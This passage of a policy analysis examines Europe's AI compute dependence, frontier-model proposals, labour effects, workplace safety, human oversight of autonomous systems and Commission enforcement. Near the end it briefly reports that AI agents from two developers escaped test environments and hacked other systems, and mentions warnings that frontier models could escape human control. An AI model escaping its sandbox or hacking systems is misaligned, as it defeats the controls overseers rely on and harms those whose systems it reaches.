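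A 15% share by 2030 is therefore very unlikely, and it may be the wrong target, though it probably appeals because it is close to Europe's share of the world economy. The compute needed to keep European hospitals, trains and banks running doesn't rise when a company elsewhere builds another training site. To survive a cut-off, Europe needs enough machines to run good models for its most important uses, and it could set that amount as its target. It would be much smaller than 36 GW, and Europe could have it years earlier.

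### Why estimates of today's share differ

According to Lagarde, the United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%, a fifteenth of the American share. The EU official cited by taz put Europe's total data-centre capacity at about a third of America's. Both figures can be right, because the official counted data centres of every kind, and a United Nations study that taz also mentions found that AI accounted for only 20% of data centres' load in 2025. Europe has a respectable share of ordinary data centres but very few of the huge sites full of AI chips.

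The 5% is also less certain than it looks. Lagarde's 75% for the United States matches an estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. That paper's list of large AI systems covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total. Companies often keep the size of their clusters secret, and Chinese companies have had particular reason to do so since the United States restricted chip sales. Estimates can also differ in whether they cover all of Europe or only the EU, which excludes Britain and Norway, and in whether they measure chips, electricity or calculations per second. Europe's share of calculations per second would be lower if its chips were older.

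Who controls the machines matters more for dependence than Europe's share of them. Soares describes three European projects. Mistral, the French developer, has arranged for 13,800 Nvidia chips near Paris, and Deutsche Telekom is installing nearly 10,000 in Munich. At Sines, in Portugal, the British company Nscale is building a site for Microsoft that will start with 12,600 chips and grow to more than 66,000 from 2027. All three count towards Europe's share. But the Microsoft site will be almost three times the size of the other two combined, and an order from the US government to Microsoft could apply to it, so Europe could reach a 15% share and still be nearly as exposed as before.

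Almost all of these chips come from Nvidia, and much of the world's AI code relies on Nvidia's CUDA software. The Centre for European Policy Studies calls this an "Nvidia dependency trap". This dependence is less severe than relying on a model in California, because a chip in Munich keeps working after a dispute begins. But until Europe has its own chips, it limits what Europe can achieve, however much it builds.

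### The case for European frontier models

Some people think Europe will need better than "good enough" models. The Centre for Future Generations, another Brussels think tank, proposed in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) that European countries should pool researchers and compute in one large public-private institution, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. It would develop trustworthy general-purpose models at the frontier, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The centre estimated that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The scenario *Europe 2031* also argues for European frontier models.

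The proposal deals with all three risks. A European institution has no reason to overcharge European hospitals, no foreign government can order it to stop serving them, and it wouldn't reserve its best version for Americans. The price of €35 billion is high but not absurd. Lagarde said in March that the largest training runs were approaching $1 billion each, so the money would pay for several attempts and for the experiments, salaries and machines behind them. It is also about 3% of what a 15% share of world compute might cost.

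Another argument is that catching up gets harder the longer Europe waits, because AI now helps to develop its successors. If this lets the leading laboratories progress twice as fast, a European model one year behind them has as much ground to make up as one two years behind did before. The leaders can then use their next model to speed up again. Followers can also speed up by using the models they can buy, which slows the growth of the gap. But they lose this benefit if developers give their own researchers much better models than they sell to customers, or if governments restrict exports. On this view, a second mover can't count on staying only seven months behind, as Chinese developers have so far.

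If the lead widens by itself, Europe has good reason to take the frontier seriously, but the case that it can get there is weaker, because the lead would also widen while Europe spends three years setting up an institution, hiring researchers and connecting a site to the grid. Scientists at CERN could share a particle accelerator because nobody was racing them to sell its results. For a joint AI project, 27 governments would have to agree on one site and one director, and the project would then have to move as fast as a private laboratory. A European frontier model would protect Europe from an American order to Anthropic, but the project would start with Nvidia chips, and an American government determined to stop it could still block the sale of the next generation of hardware.

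### Whether leverage and choice of supplier are enough

Those who would rather not spend the money reply that Europe has leverage and alternatives. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The EU makes up a fifth of the world's AI market, and leading American technology companies get about a quarter of their revenue from Europe. Lagarde used these facts in her March speech as part of her case for cooperation, arguing that nobody can build AI alone.

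Europe had all of this leverage in June, and the withdrawal happened anyway. Revenue from European customers gives Anthropic a strong reason to serve Europe, but Anthropic didn't make the decision to withdraw. A large market therefore gives Europe little protection against export controls, though it does protect Europe well against high prices, which companies set.

Threatening to withhold ASML's machines is a better response to a government that cuts off access, at least in theory. China showed that such leverage can work in October 2025, when it announced sweeping controls on rare earths and the United States agreed to a truce within weeks. But China was willing to hurt its customers, and it has fewer allies among them than Europe has among its own. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from shipping machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, and the first effects would be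 on the new chips that Europe itself wants to buy. The United States could also retaliate against ASML directly, because the company makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. The threat might deter a long and deliberate cut-off, but it is far out of proportion to a 19-day dispute over one model.

Having a choice of suppliers worked better in June. A European firm that lost access to Claude Fable 5 could switch to another American model the same day. But the US government also had a say in when OpenAI released its model, so relying on three American suppliers is closer to relying on one than it appears. Including Chinese suppliers would widen the choice. After Lagarde's speech in Vienna, *GT Voice*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presented China as one of Europe's "reliable partners" and said the country had always opposed using technological monopolies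 to block supply chains. But the following month, as von der Leyen noted, China proposed export controls of its own.

Open-weight models proved the most dependable option in 2026, because neither government can take back a model that a European company has already downloaded. A factory that uses one to inspect castings could keep using it for years. The protection weakens with time, because export controls could block later versions, but it costs almost nothing and is available now. Someone in Europe has to keep copies of the best open models, test them on the tasks that matter, and have machines ready to run them. The control layer and a modest amount of European-owned compute would meet most of these needs.

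That is probably enough for the factories, farms and hospitals Snabe has in mind, but it is not enough for work in which being second means losing, above all cyber-security and parts of defence. The model that stayed restricted after 1 July was the kind that finds weaknesses in software. If Europe spends €35 billion on a frontier model of its own, it should do so for security rather than manufacturing productivity, and judge the project by whether it protects banks and power grids.

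## Effects on workers, safety and public trust

Snabe wants AI to start with work where Europe is short of workers. In a dpa interview that Rhein-Zeitung published on 1 December, he named farm work and lorry driving. He said that some of today's work isn't particularly human, and that perhaps people should never have had to do it. As robots take it over, workers would train for more demanding jobs, and retirements would solve part of the problem anyway.

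About 80% of the people who will be working in 2030 already have jobs, according to Key4biz's report on the blueprint, so schools and universities can prepare only a fifth of that workforce. Snabe therefore recommends early retraining, safety nets, and changes to tax and welfare before automation has widespread effects.

### Filling vacancies and replacing workers

Robots that fill vacancies don't put anyone out of work, and Europe has many vacancies. Bracy reports in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* that, according to the blueprint, health care is short of about 1.2 million doctors, nurses and midwives. Robots could move supplies around hospitals and help lift patients.

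A haulage company will buy a driverless lorry if it costs less than a driver, even if the company has no vacancies. The International Road Transport Union, which represents hauliers, counted about 426,000 unfilled driving jobs in Europe in 2024, compared with over three million working drivers. Driverless lorries could therefore take over about one driving job in eight before they replaced anyone. About a third of drivers are over 55, and if nobody took their places as they retired over the next ten years, that share could rise to about two in five. A technology that is painless when introduced over ten years can cause mass redundancies when introduced over three, which is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's wish to see AI in hospitals, factories and farms within months.

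Trade unionists also question the labour shortages. Social Europe's *Europe’s Industrial Tsunami Demands a Quality Jobs Act* argues that workers avoid construction, manufacturing and care partly because the jobs are insecure and badly paid. Snabe agrees that some of these jobs are bad, but he would automate them, while the unions would improve them. Better pay would probably bring back some trained nurses who have left the profession, but it seems less likely to persuade many young people to spend their nights in a lorry cab.

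### What has happened to jobs so far

European industry is losing jobs quickly, mostly for reasons other than AI. The Commission estimated in June 2026 that the EU had been losing 27,000 industrial jobs a month for two years, according to TASR's *ETUC*. Social Europe gives a lower figure, about 210,000 manufacturing jobs lost in 2025, and attributes the losses to energy prices, American tariffs and Chinese overcapacity. Total EU employment still grew by about a million that year.

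The European studies of firms and workers found no job losses from AI, but their data end in 2024, before companies had today's agents. Losses may also appear first among people who never get hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Other economists dispute how much of this decline AI caused. Retraining current employees wouldn't help graduates who can't get a first job.

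The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) warned in June that, without protective measures, AI in production could raise unemployment more than the financial crisis did. EU unemployment rose from about 7% in 2008 to more than 11% in 2013. A rise of that size today would leave over eight million more people unemployed. If they all came from manufacturing, which employs a little over 30 million, more than a quarter of its workers would have to lose their jobs and not find others, and no evidence so far points to losses on that scale.

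A shock of this size is easier to imagine if it also affects office jobs. The Centre for Future Generations points out that AI now reaches creative and decision-making jobs that people had long considered safe. It wants the EU to stress-test its preparations, much as bank supervisors calculate which banks would survive a housing crash. Governments could work out, for instance, what would happen to their pension systems if a tenth of office jobs disappeared within two years.

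AI can also make a job worse without eliminating it. The ETUC's Giulio Romani told members of the European Parliament in April that call centres use AI to monitor employees' tone of voice and that warehouse workers struggle to keep up with automated targets, according to Info.sk's *AI sa zneužíva na kontrolu zamestnancov, varujú európske odbory*. The ETUC wants workers to have the right to challenge and overturn automated decisions, and it wants employers to assess the risks before introducing a system. Gabriele Bischoff, a German Social Democrat in the Parliament, called for rules on management by algorithm when the Commission presented its jobs roadmap in December 2025, according to EUobserver's *EU quality jobs roadmap dismissed as 'empty rhetoric'*. industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions, still welcomed the Commission's 2025 plan to boost European AI, provided that the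 technology is trustworthy and safe.

### Retraining, tax and welfare

Retraining works best when workers can move to a similar job with better prospects. IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026) summarises a World Economic Forum survey of employers around the world, who expect AI to create 19 million jobs and displace 18 million by 2032. AI would therefore hardly change the total number of jobs, but 44% of the jobs most similar to a shrinking one are also shrinking. A web developer can move into a growing kind of software work, but none of the jobs in the survey that resemble a cashier's is growing.

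The employers expect 64 of every 100 workers to need training. They plan to train 31 for their current jobs and 19 for new ones, which leaves 14 without planned training. The same share of EU workers would be about 28 million people. In 2025 the share left without training was 11 in 100, so employers expect the problem to grow.

The Apply AI Strategy includes sector-specific courses through an AI Skills Academy, with extra attention to workers who may lose their jobs, according to EUobserver's *EU Commission to unveil its new sectoral AI uptake strategy*. Courses help an inspector at a toolmaker learn when to overrule a camera. But a 56-year-old lorry driver who trains for two years as a robot technician needs an income in the meantime and then an employer willing to hire a beginner of 58. Income support until retirement may be more useful to him than a course.

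EU governments raise about half of their tax revenue from work, so they can lose revenue when AI replaces workers. Suppose a driver costs a haulage company €50,000 a year, of which €18,000 goes to the state in income tax and social contributions. The company replaces the driver with a €30,000 subscription to self-driving software. If the company pays 25% tax on the €20,000 it saves, the state recovers €5,000 of the €18,000 it has lost, and may also have to pay the driver unemployment benefit. The state can tax the software supplier's profit only if the supplier earns that profit in the country.

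Snabe is right that reform should come early, because tax and pension systems take years to change. But national governments control most of these policies, and EU tax laws normally need the agreement of all 27 member states. Few finance ministers will want to raise taxes on profits or property to replace revenue they haven't lost yet.

### Errors on machines and patients

Someone can correct a chatbot's wrong date in a letter before posting it, but nobody can review the decision of a forklift's automatic brake, which has to work within a fraction of a second. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an article from the ETUC, gives the hypothetical example of such a brake failing to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes. The driver stops just in time, but the system has kept no record that would show whether the sensors, the training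 data or the AI itself was at fault.

Small error rates add up in this kind of work. Suppose the system misses one person in 10,000, and a warehouse has 50 forklifts that each meet 20 people a day. The warehouse would have 1,000 encounters a day and, on average, one miss every ten days. At the same error rate, an office that sends 1,000 letters a day would have to correct one letter every ten days. The forklift may still be safer with the system than without it, as long as the driver keeps watching.

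People tend to check a machine's work less carefully when it is usually right. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

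Workers may also lose skills when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had started using AI for colonoscopies. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could have contributed to the drop. But hospitals shouldn't assume that their doctors will perform as well as before if the system fails.

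### What preserving human agency would require

According to IO+, the blueprint's first principle is that AI must preserve human agency. For a system that acts by itself, this requires at least limits on what it may do, a record of what it did, and a person who can stop it.

With Snabe's "co-farmer", for example, the farmer could let the AI start the irrigation pump but cap its daily water use, let it order up to €500 of supplies, and forbid it to spray near houses. Software outside the AI model should enforce these limits, so that a faulty or hacked model can't lift them. The record should include the sensor readings, the model version, the action taken and any approval by a person. Without those details, the farmer, the tractor maker and the software company could blame one another for a ruined crop.

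Stopping the system safely can be hard. A tractor can halt in a field, but a driverless lorry has to leave the motorway first, and a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing. The person in charge also needs time to notice the problem. If each robot needs three minutes of attention an hour, one supervisor with 20 robots is busy for the whole hour and can't deal with two emergencies at once. Companies therefore have to spend some of the savings from automation on supervisors, and they will be tempted to cut back on them.

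EU law already contains part of this. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires self-learning machines to stay within a set task and space, to record decisions that affect safety, and to allow correction at all times. The ETUC therefore slightly overstates the gap when it says the regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties. But the regulation has nothing like the AI Act's rules on training data, and manufacturers keep the safety records for the authorities, so a workplace safety representative has no automatic right to see them.

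Under the simplification agreed in May, the Commission has until August 2028 to add the missing safeguards to the machinery rules. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the ETUC points out that standards can't create protections that aren't in the law. Snabe wants faster deployment during these two years, so the Commission would do well to finish much earlier.

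### Whether the Commission manages the risks

Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of von der Leyen, said the Commission had failed to adapt to AI's rapid development and wasn't enforcing the AI Act effectively enough. He pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI agents and called for rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, according to 24 Chasa. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's commission on AI, urged European politicians and bishops to respond more clearly to warnings that frontier models could escape human control. Czerny said he hadn't yet used AI but considered it his moral duty to try it.

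In the same account, the Commission's spokesperson described Snabe's seminar but didn't answer either man. The Commission has a better answer in the powers it gained under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict a model or take it off the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

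Voss spoke less than two months after these powers began, which is early to judge how the Commission uses them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The cases will test both the Commission and the scope of the AI Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers think the exemption covers these incidents.

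The Commission's new powers also fit Snabe's programme poorly, because they apply to developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the products he wants to see in factories and hospitals, and the main duties for high-risk products don't start until 2027 and 2028.

Voss has a good case on liability. He led the European Parliament's work on an AI liability law that the Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025. New product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a worker injured by a faulty AI brake can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. But only individuals can claim under these rules. If an AI agent hacks the toolmaker and stops production for a week, the toolmaker has to rely on a contract or prove fault under national law, and it may not know who was running the agent.

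Czerny's warning applies less directly to Snabe's advice. A small model that predicts bearing failures won't escape human control. The danger comes from capable general agents with access to machines, passwords and money, and European companies would deploy those too, whoever built them. Leaving development to others doesn't protect Europe from this risk, and it gives European engineers less opportunity to study it.

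### Whether "AI first" assumes its benefits

Other critics think the Commission takes AI's usefulness for granted. According to EUobserver, von der Leyen explained the "AI first" policy in October 2025 by telling firms and public bodies that their first question about any new problem should be how AI could help. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, object that this imposes AI on people regardless of its merit. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, had already called for "rigorous scrutiny" of the premise that investing in AI benefits society.

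The phrase "regardless of merit" is unfair to the written policy, which asks organisations to consider AI and leaves them free to reject it. But von der Leyen's question comes too early. A toolmaker with scratched parts should first find out what is scratching them. If the parts knock together in a metal tray, a padded tray for €200 may work better than a camera for €30,000. The measured benefits also justify some caution. European firms that use AI gain about 4% in productivity on average, but small firms, which the Commission most wants to persuade, show no measurable gain.

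The critics are also right that some of the Commission's evidence was weak. In 2025 von der Leyen said that AI would approach human reasoning the following year. An EUobserver opinion writer asked for the documents behind this claim and waited more than four months, until the European Ombudsman intervened. The Commission then cited essays and books by technology executives. It should have had better sources, although the forecast has held up well, given how far frontier models have improved since.

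Shrishak and Birhane's example of the cost is weaker. The Commission expects its chatbot project, GPT@EC, to cost about €7 million over three years. That is around €73 a year for each of the Commission's roughly 32,000 staff, which the project would recover if it saved each of them a couple of hours a year.

Voss and Czerny fear that AI is powerful and poorly controlled, while Shrishak and Birhane doubt that it is as useful as its sellers promise. Trials that compare AI with ordinary practice, as the Swedish mammography trial did, would address much of both concerns, because they measure the benefit and reveal harm before thousands of hospitals depend on the system. The Commission could make such trials a condition of public funding for the blueprint's larger projects.

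### Public trust

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a Eurobarometer survey that the Commission published in February 2025, over 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively and over 70% thought they improve productivity. But 84% said AI needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace.

People trust the large suppliers much less. In a YouGov poll reported by Rhein-Zeitung, only 29% of Germans trusted companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to protect their personal data, and 66% did not. People vs. Big Tech, an alliance of campaign groups, commissioned the poll. Because it asked about American technology companies, it is weak evidence of whether Germans would trust a German hospital or machine maker. European suppliers could benefit from this distrust if they can show that they handle data better.

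Distrust could do the most damage in health care, where Snabe's plans for prevention depend on millions of patient records. Under the European Health Data Space, patients can refuse to let others reuse their records. In England, more than a million people opted out of sharing their health records in a single month in the summer of 2021, after the government announced a new collection of family doctors' data with little explanation. The government had to postpone the scheme.
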